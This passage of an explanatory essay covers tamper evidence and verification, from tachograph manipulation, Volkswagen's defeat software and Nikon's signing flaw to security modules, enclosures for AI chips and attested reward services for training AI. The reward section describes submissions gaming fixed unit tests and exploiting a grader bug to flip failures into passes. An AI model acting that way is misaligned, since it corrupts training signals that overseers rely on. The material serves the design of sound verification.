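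Encryption requires the motion sensor and the vehicle unit to share a key, which somebody has to put into both. Giving garages keys by telephone would have invited abuse, since fitters had long conspired with drivers, so the designers chose pairing instead. A new vehicle unit accepts the first motion sensor that sends it a secret key, and from then on accepts data only from that sensor. If the sensor breaks, a workshop can use a special card to wipe the key so the unit will accept a replacement. The unit permanently logs each reset, which should make an unexplained change of sensor easy to spot. In one model, however, the unit logged a reset under the same error code as a power cut.

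### A genuine sensor with false surroundings

Pairing stops a driver from substituting another sensor or feeding pulses into the cable, but it can't establish that the genuine sensor is responding to the lorry's own gearbox. Once digital tachographs were on sale, vendors also sold equipment that simulated motion at the sensor. The sensor encrypted the false pulses correctly, so the vehicle unit accepted them.

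A magnet can have a similar effect by disturbing the sensor. trans.info's *Lorry 'rested' while driving* describes a case near Santiago in Spain, where officers stopped a lorry they had just seen moving and found that its tachograph had recorded rest. They found a magnet by the sensor, and when they removed it the tachograph worked normally. Seeing the lorry move had in effect given the officers a second measurement, without which they would have had only a plausible record from an undamaged device.

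Both tricks change what reaches the sensor, like the lead sheet in front of a radiation detector, so a stronger cipher would not stop either. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital Tachograph* (2017), the European Commission's security specification for the motion sensor, lists both electromagnetic attack and disconnection from the gearbox as threats. It relies on seals, periodic inspections and random police checks to protect the connection to the gearbox.

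### A second source of motion data

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) required new tachographs, from October 2012, to check the motion sensor against at least one independent source of motion data. If the sensor reads zero for more than a minute while the other source shows movement, the unit records a "vehicle motion conflict". The sensor must also either resist magnetic fields or cause the unit to log a fault when exposed to them.

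The rule left some gaps. It did not require anyone to replace a working tachograph, so an old one could stay in use for the life of the lorry, about ten years. The vehicle unit had to record a conflict when the sensor read zero, but manufacturers could choose whether it also recorded one when the sensor read too low. The driver's card did not store these conflicts, so an inspector had to read the vehicle unit to find them.

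The "smart" tachograph, compulsory in newly registered lorries since June 2019, adds a satellite receiver. The vehicle unit compares the satellite speed with the motion sensor's at least every ten seconds. Over five minutes this gives 30 differences. The unit discards the six largest, so that a short tunnel does not cause an alarm, and averages the other 24. If the average exceeds 10 km/h, it records a conflict.

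Inside GNSS's *Speed Verification in the Smart Tachograph* reports that European Commission researchers tested this rule with three cars instead of lorries. In normal driving on a research campus and on Italian motorways, the average stayed below 1.5 km/h with a good receiver and below 2 km/h with a cheap smartphone, and there were no false alarms. The average crossed the threshold when the researchers shifted one speed record by more than about five seconds relative to the other. They conclude that a cheat now has to falsify both sources together.

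A driver could still exploit the margin, because at an average of 50 km/h a sensor could under-report speed by 20 per cent without triggering an alarm. That might help disguise speeding or distance, but it would do little to hide working hours. To record driving as rest, the sensor would have to show the lorry as stationary, and at 80 km/h that discrepancy would be eight times the threshold.

Anderson describes decoys that pick up satellite signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another, which makes a receiver report the wrong location. The second version of the smart tachograph therefore has to use authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite system. According to an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the authentication service would not be ready when the first of these tachographs went into vehicles. *From Testing to Operations*, published by the European Union's space agency,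 EUSPA, gives the service's start date as 24 July 2025. Authentication exposes invented signals, but a decoy that rebroadcasts genuine ones also rebroadcasts their authentication, so EUSPA goes too far in calling the resulting data tamper-proof. Against such a decoy, comparing the satellite data with the motion sensor's is better protection, because the false journey would have to match the lorry's real speed from moment to moment.

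This time the European Union ordered replacements. Vehicles in international transport had to switch to the second smart version by the end of 2024 if they had paper-chart or ordinary digital tachographs, and by 18 August 2025 if they had the first smart version, according to EU Reporter. Since 1 July 2026 the requirement has also covered vans of more than 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders for payment.

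### What the checks find

In one week of February 2021, police in up to 19 countries checked about 329,000 lorries and buses and found 796 manipulated digital tachographs, or roughly one in 400. ROADPOL (2021), the European traffic police network, compared this with 321 cases among about 206,000 lorries the previous October and concluded that manipulation was rising. Manipulation may have risen, but the count also depends on which countries take part and how thoroughly their officers check. Neither figure includes manipulations that the officers missed.

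The European Union's statistics cover far more checks but separate the offences less clearly. Authorities checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside in 2021 and 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Together with visits to company premises, these checks found about 3.03 million offences. About 360,000 of them, or 12 per cent, concerned the recording equipment, a category that combines faults, misuse and deliberate manipulation. Inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 working days checked at company premises, where they can compare a tachograph's record with other documents, and 2.11 at the roadside. The number of devices that officers had for analysing tachograph data fell from 13,031 to 8,336.

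Anderson cites a survey of 1,060 British convictions from before the digital tachograph, in which about 70 per cent of the offences exploited procedure without tampering with the sensor. For example, two drivers might start from opposite ends of a ten-hour route and swap lorries halfway, producing charts that made it look as if each had stopped there for the night. About 20 per cent of the offences involved the power supply, cables or seals, and about 6 per cent the instrument itself. Hidden electronic devices accounted for under 1 per cent, but they were extremely hard to find, so convictions probably understate their use.

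Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, written before the change to smartcards, predicted large-scale card forgery and manipulation of the system as a whole. Drivers have since got around the cards without forgery, for example by borrowing a friend's card or obtaining a second one under an address in another country. The vehicle unit then signs an accurate record of the lorry's movements but attributes them to the wrong person.

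Anderson thinks that Europe needed more enforcement, not better technology. In March 2018, Britain began letting officers issue roadside fines for past offences in drivers' records, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold. That is good evidence that enforcement had been weak. But officers can fine drivers for past offences only if the records show them, so enforcement still needs either a trustworthy sensor or something to check it against. Britain checks a sample of recorded journeys against its number-plate cameras, which drivers don't control.

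### The camera that signed other pictures

Some cameras now sign photographs as they take them. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), under which an image carries a signed record of its origin called Content Credentials. Nikon (2024) said the technology would make it easier to verify that images are authentic, and the company released it for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025).

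A week later, a photographer named Adam Horshack found that the camera could sign "photos it didn't take", in the words of a forum post by snapsy (2025) in *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available*. The fault was in a function that combines several exposures into one picture. According to Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary*, the camera did not check whether the image chosen as the first exposure was authentic. It could therefore build a picture on an unsigned image and sign the result as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that such a picture passed authentication checks.

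Horshack got the camera's own software to accept an image that had not come through the lens, without stealing the private key or forging a signature. In the tachograph, the false data came from manipulating what the sensor measured. Both devices applied their cryptography after the false data had entered, so the cryptography made that data more convincing.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It then told users it would revoke the certificates that tie each camera's key to Nikon. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* explains that this invalidated every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Photographers also lost the credentials on their genuine pictures, because the signatures could not be used to tell genuine pictures from forgeries.

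Revocation also works only if the person checking the picture learns of it. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that some verification sites still accepted Horshack's falsified images. For this reason, PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) argued that the camera's manufacturer could not fix the problem alone.

If the camera works properly, a valid credential shows that a certified device signed the picture and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the scene was what it appears to be. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen or a staged event, because light from the screen or the actors reached its sensor. The signature also doesn't verify a caption that somebody else added. Many cameras don't sign anything, so a missing credential is no evidence that a picture is false.

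### The cars that recognised their test

Volkswagen misled regulators about its diesel cars' emissions without tampering with the measuring equipment. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate that its type meets the emissions limits, based on a laboratory test. The car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

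American law calls such software a "defeat device", though it does not defeat anything in the sense used for seals. The laboratory's analyser accurately measured exhaust that was clean during the test, and its record was genuine, but the regulator wanted to know about the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen had put a hidden switch in the car being tested, whereas arms control inspectors worry about one in the measuring instrument.

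EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. *Defeat Devices* (Yacobucci, 2015) says that, according to EPA, Volkswagen had admitted equipping nearly half a million cars with software to circumvent emissions tests, and it puts nitrogen oxide emissions at 10 to 40 times the standard. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* puts the number of cars at about 482,000. If they all drove average distances at those emission rates, they would have emitted as much nitrogen oxide as roughly 5 to 19 million cars that just met the standard.

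Running more laboratory tests or testing a random sample of cars would not have helped. The software in every car could detect a laboratory test from the same cues, so the regulator would have kept getting clean results.

Researchers found the gap by measuring exhaust on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits 2014 work by West Virginia University with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. On-road testers carry portable analysers in the car and drive in ordinary traffic, so there is no standard test for the software to detect. Emissions were high both in older models, which trap nitrogen oxides, and in newer ones, which treat the exhaust with urea, so a single faulty component was an unlikely explanation.

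Road measurements are less repeatable than laboratory ones because hills, traffic and weather all affect the exhaust. A car might emit 50% more on the road than in the laboratory without any cheating. Road emissions ten or more times the laboratory figure are much harder to explain this way, but even that gap did not identify the cause. After seeing the researchers' results, EPA and the California Air Resources Board investigated until they found the software. A manufacturer that kept its cheating within the ordinary difference between road and laboratory results would have been far harder to catch.

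## Security modules that erase their secrets when opened

A tachograph or a signing camera contains a secret key, and the device's owner often has the most reason to steal it. Anyone who extracted the key could sign any record. To prevent this, engineers developed the hardware security module, a small computer in a protective enclosure that stores keys, uses them on request and erases them when it detects an intrusion. Banks use these modules to protect the keys behind card payments. IBM (1998) gives postal meters as another use, since a meter counts postage on the premises of a customer who would benefit from a low count.

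IBM's 4758, a card that plugs into a larger computer, was the first module to pass the US government's tests at their highest level. IBM has since released newer cards that work on much the same principles, including the 4770.

### Inside the enclosure

A membrane surrounds the IBM 4758's circuits. Piercing it changes its electrical properties, and an always-on monitoring circuit then erases the keys by short-circuiting the memory that holds them. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001) explain in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* that they did this in hardware because software would be too slow and unreliable.

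Damage to a protective layer can produce only a weak signal. *Current Research on Containment Technologies for Verification Activities* (Smartt, Krementz and Kuhn) describes a conductive fabric for wrapping nuclear containers. In one test, researchers measured the resistance across a 30-centimetre sheet while cutting it in half. About a second before the cut was complete, the resistance had risen only from 5.29 to 5.42 ohms, or 2.5 per cent. A small hole would presumably change it much less. Temperature also affects the resistance, so a threshold low enough to catch a small hole would cause false alarms unless the system corrected for temperature.

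An attacker might also try to stop the erasure from working. The memory that holds the secrets normally loses its contents soon after it loses power. But *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, from the University of Cambridge, reports that memory colder than −20 °C can retain its contents for many minutes, long enough for someone to cut through the outer layers. X-rays cause a similar problem. The 4758 therefore has temperature and radiation sensors that trigger the erasure.

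A security module also monitors its power supply, because a precisely timed voltage disturbance can make an unprotected chip accept software it should reject (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

A security module should not erase its keys at every unusual reading, because then a failed cooling fan could make a bank lose its keys. Weingart (1999), in *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*, distinguishes between conditions outside the card's operating range, which only reset it, and more extreme conditions, which count as tampering. IBM (2023) gives the temperature limits for the 4770. Below 0 °C or above 83 °C, the card stops working but keeps its secrets, and it can restart when the temperature returns to normal. Below about −38 °C or above 90 °C, it erases its secrets and never works again.

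The sensors need power even when the host computer is off, so the card has batteries and leaves the factory with its protection already running. The card treats a dead battery as tampering, because an attacker could otherwise disable the sensors by letting the batteries run down. The 4758 warns when the battery is low, but someone still has to notice the warning and replace the battery, so the use protocol matters as much here as it does for seals.

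Battery-backed memory is expensive and small, and most of the card's data sits in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Dyer and colleagues point out that no device is guaranteed to have enough power to erase flash during an attack. They therefore encrypted any secrets in flash and kept the encryption key in the battery-backed memory. Erasing the key makes those secrets unreadable. The 4770 works similarly.

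### Why a working key is evidence

Each 4758 generates its own pair of keys in the factory, and IBM signs a certificate for the public key. The private key stays inside the card. To check a distant card, the monitor sends it a random number. The card includes the number in a report on its condition, signs the report with the private key, and sends it back. The monitor verifies the signature and the chain of certificates leading back to IBM.

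A valid reply shows that the private key still exists. If the card held the only copy, and opening the card would have erased it, nobody has opened the card. The random number rules out a reply recorded earlier. Dyer and colleagues write that an opened card might still run the same programs but could no longer authenticate itself. The same reasoning applies to the anti-evidence seals from Los Alamos.

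The conclusion depends on both premises. An intruder might get through the membrane without triggering the erasure, or copy a key without opening the card. Electrical emissions and power consumption can reveal what a processor is calculating, so the 4758 has aluminium shielding and a filter on its power supply. The Cambridge researchers extracted a banking key from a 4758 using a sequence of commands that IBM's software accepted. The card would still have correctly passed its health check afterwards, because nobody had opened it.

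A missing reply is much harder to interpret, because someone may have attacked the card, let its battery die, left it in a freezing warehouse or unplugged a cable. The 4770 can report what kind of event triggered the erasure, and IBM recommends comparing this with other logs. But a card that has lost its keys can't sign the report, so a distant monitor may have to rely on the host's account of what happened.

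### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US government buys modules that meet the FIPS 140-3 standard, which has four security levels, each adding requirements to the one below. The table summarises the main physical requirements, as described by atsec (2019), a testing company, and in AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
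| 2 | Tamper evidence, and an opaque covering that hides the circuits |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating that resists probes, and erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and erasure across the whole enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

Level 3 also covers abnormal temperatures and voltages. The manufacturer can either build in protection or show through testing that such conditions do not compromise the module. Level 4 requires built-in protection.

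The difference between the top two levels matters most when an intruder goes through a wall instead of opening the lid. IBM sold the 4758 in both forms, according to its brochure. Model 2 met Level 4 of the earlier standard, while Model 23 met Level 3 and relied mainly on a switch in the cover instead of a membrane.

The 4770 has a Level 4 certificate under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #4558* lists an end date of 21 September 2026. After that date, NIST, the agency in charge of the standard, planned to move all FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list because of the standard's age, not because of a newly discovered weakness in the card.

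A certificate covers only what lies within the module's declared boundary, not the cable that brings data to the module or the sensor at the other end.

### Card terminals with an exposed wire

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) found the same limitation in the terminals where shoppers insert a bank card and type a PIN. They examined two certified and widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both protected their secrets against tampering, but the card and the terminal exchanged the account details and the PIN unencrypted over a connection that lay partly outside the protected area.

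The researchers showed that someone with access to a terminal could tap this connection and record both. The terminal kept its keys and continued to work normally because nothing had disturbed its sensors. The attack should have cost $25,000, according to a passage from the study quoted in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, but it needed only a few household items and some practice. The Ingenico terminal even had a compartment for changing a SIM card that gave access to the wire.

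Drimer and colleagues blamed the certification process as well as the terminals. A laboratory can confirm that a terminal erases its keys when someone opens the case and still miss an attack that doesn't need those keys. Encrypting the exchange between card and terminal would have made the tap far less useful. The nuclear plant had a similar problem, because its detector signals travelled unsigned over hundreds of metres of cable.

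### Enclosures that supply their own key

Batteries run out, which limits how long a module can sit in a warehouse. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure that derives a key from its own structure instead of storing one. Engineers call such a structure a physically unclonable function.

Manufacturing leaves slight differences in the width and spacing of each cover's wires, so every cover has its own pattern of electrical measurements. When the module starts, a circuit inside measures this pattern and calculates from it the key that decrypts everything else. If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the measurements change, the calculation gives the wrong key and the data stay unreadable. The module holds no key while it is off, so it needs no battery to protect one.

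The measurements also change a little with temperature and age, and the circuit has to correct for this or the owner would lose the data on a hot day. If it corrects for too much change, it will also correct for a small hole. Once the module is running, the key is in its memory, where an intruder could try to read it. A battery-free enclosure therefore still needs sensors and rapid erasure whenever the power is on.

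### Resistance, evidence and response compared

The three kinds of protection give the monitor different information and fail in different ways.

| | Tamper-resistant | Tamper-evident | Tamper-responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Makes interference slow, difficult or expensive | Leaves a sign of interference | Detects interference and acts at once, usually by erasing keys |
| When the monitor learns of interference | Perhaps never | At the next inspection | When the device next fails to authenticate itself |
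| Must someone inspect it? | Not for the barrier to work, but a breach may otherwise go unnoticed | Yes | No, but someone must check its signatures |
| Cost of a false alarm | None, because it has no alarm | An investigation and perhaps a false accusation | Lost keys and often a ruined device |
| Does it work if nobody responds? | Yes, until the attacker gets through | No | It protects the keys, but the monitor must still stop trusting the device |
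| Typical failure | The attacker has enough time or better tools | Nobody looks closely, or the intruder repairs or replaces the seal | The attacker avoids the sensors or finds the data outside the enclosure |

*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) compares enclosures made of materials that show damage with electronic sensors that detect intrusion. The materials need no power, but they get scratched in ordinary industrial use, and inspectors may have trouble seeing the back of the enclosure. The sensors can report an intrusion immediately, but they need power and cost more.

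A sensor also needs a permanent record or an irreversible response. Smartt and Gastelum give the example of a light sensor in a dark container. If the sensor showed only the current light level, an intruder could close the lid again and the next inspector would see no sign of the opening. Erasing a key solves this problem because closing the lid does not restore the key.

Designers can make the casing resist attack to give the module more time to erase its keys. The 4770 erases its keys in less than a millisecond, during which a drill advancing a millimetre per second would move less than a thousandth of a millimetre. ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015) includes a much faster attack, shaped explosive charges, whose jets could cross a card well within a millisecond. Even a slight delay from the casing could then decide whether the module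 erases its keys in time.

Physical evidence of tampering is useful when the module fails to erase its secrets. If an intruder finds a gap in the membrane and reads the key without triggering the sensors, the card will still pass every remote check, and a hole in its coating may be the only sign of the attack. IBM's instructions for the 4770 require no outside inspection of the card. That is reasonable for a bank that keeps the card in its own locked room, but a monitor whose card sits on a hostile host's premises has good reason to inspect it.

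The Ceramic Seal, a prototype from Sandia and another American laboratory, combines all these methods in a body about 25 millimetres high. Smartt and colleagues chose a ceramic strong enough for industrial use but likely to shatter if someone tries to open it. A fluorescent coating shows damage under ultraviolet light. Conductive layers inside detect an intrusion electronically, and the seal uses a secret key to authenticate its reports. An intruder who avoided the conductive layers might still damage the coating. Even a perfect copy of the ceramic body would lack the key needed to authenticate reports.

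### Enclosures for AI chips

Several recent proposals would have AI chips report on how or where their owners use them. Governments could then check compliance with a treaty or an export rule without seeing a company's models. The owner is the host, and may have thousands of chips and years to try to tamper with them.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, describe a location check in which a server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,500 kilometres away. The server recognises the chip by a secret key, so an owner who extracted the key could ship the chip to a forbidden country and leave another computer behind to answer with it. Tee and Happel propose recognising the chip by its physical characteristics instead, and their method identified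 chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests.

A more ambitious design would put the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls the second processor a guarantee processor. It could count the calculations in a training run and sign the total. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the signing key, and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The circuit that blows the fuses would have no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Few governments would buy chips that a rival might be able to destroy from abroad, so owners would want this assurance for much the same reason that a host wants certification in arms control.

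Petrie and Aarne argue that the right kind of protection depends on what the chips' owner has promised. If the owner only has to show what its chips did in the past, tamper evidence is enough, provided that the owner can't secretly tamper with a large number of chips. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because an owner who no longer cared about being caught could tear off the enclosures and train whatever it liked. Tamper evidence would not stop this. Stopping it would require disabling the chips, because they could still calculate after their signing keys were erased.

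That makes false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them. Petrie and Aarne therefore want false alarms to be rare, and roughly estimate that owners might accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in costs under ordinary conditions.

Heat is another obstacle. Dyer and colleagues found that the 4758's sealed package made cooling difficult and limited the speed of its components. Its processor ran at 99 megahertz. AI chips produce far more heat, and an opening or metal part that carries it away could also give an intruder a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that engineers have not yet tested tamper protection extensively on these chips.

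Existing standards may also be too weak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that FIPS 140-3 was not written explicitly to address attacks by well-funded states. The paper proposes a stronger enclosure for a related purpose, stopping such states from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and cites estimates that protection at that level would take 18 months to four years to develop.

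Petrie and Aarne want the systems ready by 2027, but deployment would take longer. They estimate that chips with built-in protection would displace older ones in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Even if work had begun in April 2025, when they published, this would happen between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding enclosures to existing chips would be faster, but an owner might find it easier to separate the chip from its monitor.

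Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the enclosed guarantee processor as plausible but says it still has no working prototype. Ansari argues that treaties should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspections do, because no enclosure will keep out every state. Random inspection makes this more practical. If an owner had opened 1 per cent of 100,000 enclosures, inspectors who checked about 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one opened enclosure. An owner could open a handful with little risk, but a handful of chips would not be enough to train a large model. Inspectors would still have to recognise an opened enclosure, and the Los Alamos team's record with seals is a reason to test whether they can before relying on it.

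## Remote attestation of the program that computes a reward

A security module that still has its signing key has probably not been opened, but it could be running the wrong program. Remote attestation addresses this by having a machine send a distant party a signed report on the software it has loaded, which that party compares with what it expected.

Suppose a developer is training an AI system to write code. For each task, the system submits a program, and a reward service on a data centre server runs the program through 20 unit tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with a stored answer. A program that passes 17 tests earns a reward of 0.85. The monitor, who may be the training team or an outside auditor, wants to know that the server is using the approved grader and tests.

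The monitor can't rule out a replaced grader by logging in and listing the server's files, because someone who replaced the grader could also have replaced the program that lists files. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*.

### Measured boot

The reward server starts in stages. Its firmware starts the operating system, which starts the grader, which reads a file of settings and tests. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it and folds the hash into a register inside a protected chip. The chip is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor on the computer's main board. It changes the register by a fixed rule:

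new = H(old ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The register starts as a row of zeros, so the reward server goes through four steps:

1. *R*₁ = H(zeros ‖ H(firmware))
2. *R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ‖ H(operating system))
3. *R*₃ = H(*R*₂ ‖ H(grader))
4. *R*₄ = H(*R*₃ ‖ H(settings and tests))

The register's final value depends on all four components and on their order. To illustrate this with simple arithmetic instead of a hash function, suppose each new value is the last two digits of 7 × old + component, and the firmware, operating system and grader are the numbers 12, 30 and 45. The register goes from 0 to 12, then 14, then 43. If the grader is 46 instead of 45, the register ends at 44. If the grader loads before the operating system, it ends at 33. An attacker could easily find other components that also produce 43 with this arithmetic, but a good hash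 function makes finding such a match infeasible.

The operating system folds a grader's hash into the register before running the grader, so a false grader cannot act on the register until its own hash has been recorded. It can then add further hashes, but no command removes a hash or sets the register to a chosen value. Restarting the server clears the register, but also starts the measurements again from the firmware.

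Nothing measures the first piece of code, because no earlier stage exists. The TPM relies on software to supply the hashes, so a tampered first stage could send it the hash of the genuine firmware and then start something else. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if the first measurement is untrustworthy, the whole chain is in question. Manufacturers therefore try to make this code hard to change, for example by putting it in read-only memory.

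### The signed report

The monitor first sends the server a fresh random number. The TPM signs the number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip, and the server returns the signed report with a certificate from the manufacturer. As with IBM's security module, the random number prevents the host from replaying an old report.

The monitor can't tell from a single register value which component has changed, so the server also keeps a log of every hash it folded in. On a busy server, the log may have thousands of entries. It needs no special protection, because the monitor recomputes the register value from the logged hashes and checks it against the signed value. If the two match, the monitor compares each entry with a list of expected hashes. Machines usually have several registers, some for code and some for configuration, so changing a test's time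 limit needn't change the value that covers the grader's code.

The monitor can get the expected hashes from the software's supplier or build the grader from its source code and hash the result. Every legitimate update changes the hashes, so someone has to maintain the list of expected values. Anyone who can alter that list can make a false grader look approved.

A fresh report can contain old information. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* that the random number shows when the chip signed the values, not when it collected them. If the reward server started three weeks ago, today's report describes what it loaded then. The server's state could also change immediately after the report.

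The monitor must also connect the report to the rewards. A dishonest host could run the approved grader on one server to answer challenges and take the rewards from another. To prevent this, the service can generate a new key pair when it starts and have its public key included in the signed report. It then signs each reward with the private key. The training program can reject any reward without a valid signature from the attested service.

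### Isolating the grader inside a processor

On an ordinary server, the monitor has to trust the whole operating system, which can read and change the grader's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces this dependence. The processor hashes the software as it loads into the TEE, encrypts the TEE's memory and stops the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading or altering its contents. The processor then signs the attestation report. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates three roles, with one party running the chip, another securing it and a third controlling the data.

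Early TEEs protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This makes an existing reward service much easier to move into a TEE, though the monitor then has to trust the operating system inside the virtual machine.

Unit tests need only an ordinary processor. If the service also used a reward model, such as one trained to score the code's style, it would probably need a graphics chip too. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode in which the chip signs a report on its own firmware and settings. The virtual machine checks this report and sets up an encrypted connection before sending the chip any data. A monitor who expects reports from both the processor and the graphics chip will notice if the host has substituted a graphics chip without this protection, because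 that chip's report will be missing.

### What the monitor learns about a reward

The attested service could sign a record for every submission, containing a hash of the submitted program, a hash of the tests, the reward and a sequence number. A gap in the sequence numbers would reveal a missing record, as it does for frames of seismic data. The monitor could then answer some questions about the reward service but not others.

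| Question | Does attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the approved grader load? | Yes |
| Did it load the approved tests and settings? | Yes, if the service hashes them as it reads them |
| Which reward-model weights did it load? | Yes, if the model runs inside the attested machine |
| Which reward did each submission receive? | Yes, if the service signs every result and nobody has taken it over |
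| Do the tests distinguish good code from bad? | No |
| Are the stored answers correct? | No |
| Did a submission exploit the grader while running? | No |

A poorly designed grader passes attestation as easily as a good one. If the tests for a sorting program always use the same 20 lists, a submission can pass by storing the 20 sorted lists instead of sorting. Every hash will still match, and the signature on the reward of 1 will be valid.

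Attestation also can't correct a false input. If a stored answer treats 1900 as a leap year, the service will penalise programs that handle the calendar properly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about programs that fetch data from the web. A trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

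The last question in the table matters most for a reward service that runs other people's code. A submission might exploit a bug in the test runner to change a failed test to a pass in memory. The grader's file would be unchanged, so the register would keep its value and the next attestation would succeed. Fedorkow and colleagues describe the aim as showing that software and settings were authentic "when the device started". Linux can also hash each program it launches later, but their paper leaves continuous checks of running software to other researchers.

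Such a takeover could also falsify the log. Birkholz and colleagues require the component that produces the evidence to be isolated from the software that the evidence describes. In a simple reward service, the grader and the code that signs rewards might share one TEE. A submission that took control of the grader could then get any reward signed, and the monitor would have a complete, correctly signed set of false records.

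### Attested tests of AI models

Researchers have built attested systems for related tasks. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the one closest to a reward service, a system for testing finished models. It addresses a dispute much like the one between host and monitor in arms control. A company doesn't want to give an auditor its model, and the auditor doesn't want to give the company the test questions, because the company could train the model to answer them.

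The company and the auditor both send their secrets to a TEE. The TEE first generates a pair of keys and produces a signed report that includes the public key and the hash of its own software. Once they have checked the report, the company uses the public key to encrypt its model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which should stop the model and the test program from interfering with the rest of the software. It releases a single score, with a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. Users who later query the model through another TEE can get a signed statement that the reply came from the model with that score.

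The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without access to a graphics chip. To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. In the TEE, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full-precision model on a graphics chip. Most of that gap probably came from the compression and other differences in setup, since the compressed model scored only 52.6 per cent on an ordinary processor outside the TEE.

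Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the ordinary processor and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The TEE therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but that ratio compares the ordinary processor with the graphics chip. Speed was a bigger problem, because the TEE processed only 1.84 tokens per second. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take about nine minutes, compared with five seconds on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as fivefold with a graphics chip that supports TEEs.

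A unit-test service would avoid most of this cost because it doesn't have to run a language model. With the same number of processor cores, the TEE was only about 10 per cent slower than the unprotected machine. It cost twice as much per hour mainly because the researchers had to rent a larger machine to leave some cores for the host.

The system can attest that one model is a compressed version of another, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike, so a score for the compressed model is weak evidence about the original. Models too large for one graphics chip remain a problem. All parties also have to trust the maker of the TEE. With Nitro, Amazon both makes the TEE and runs the data centre, so it holds two of Schneier's three roles. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes a false score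 less likely, but an attacker could then steal the model or the questions by breaking any one of the TEEs.

### Trusted programs with untrusted parts

A reward service has to combine an approved grader with code that nobody has approved. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same structure. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's actions or replies for harmful or false content. People who use an agent over the internet can't tell whether its developer runs the advertised guardrail, and the developer may not want to reveal how the agent works.

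The system puts a public program containing the guardrail into a TEE, which hashes the program. The developer's private agent loads afterwards and isn't hashed, but all its messages pass through the public program. Each reply can come with a signed report containing the program's hash and a hash of the question and reply. A user can check the report offline in about 5 milliseconds.

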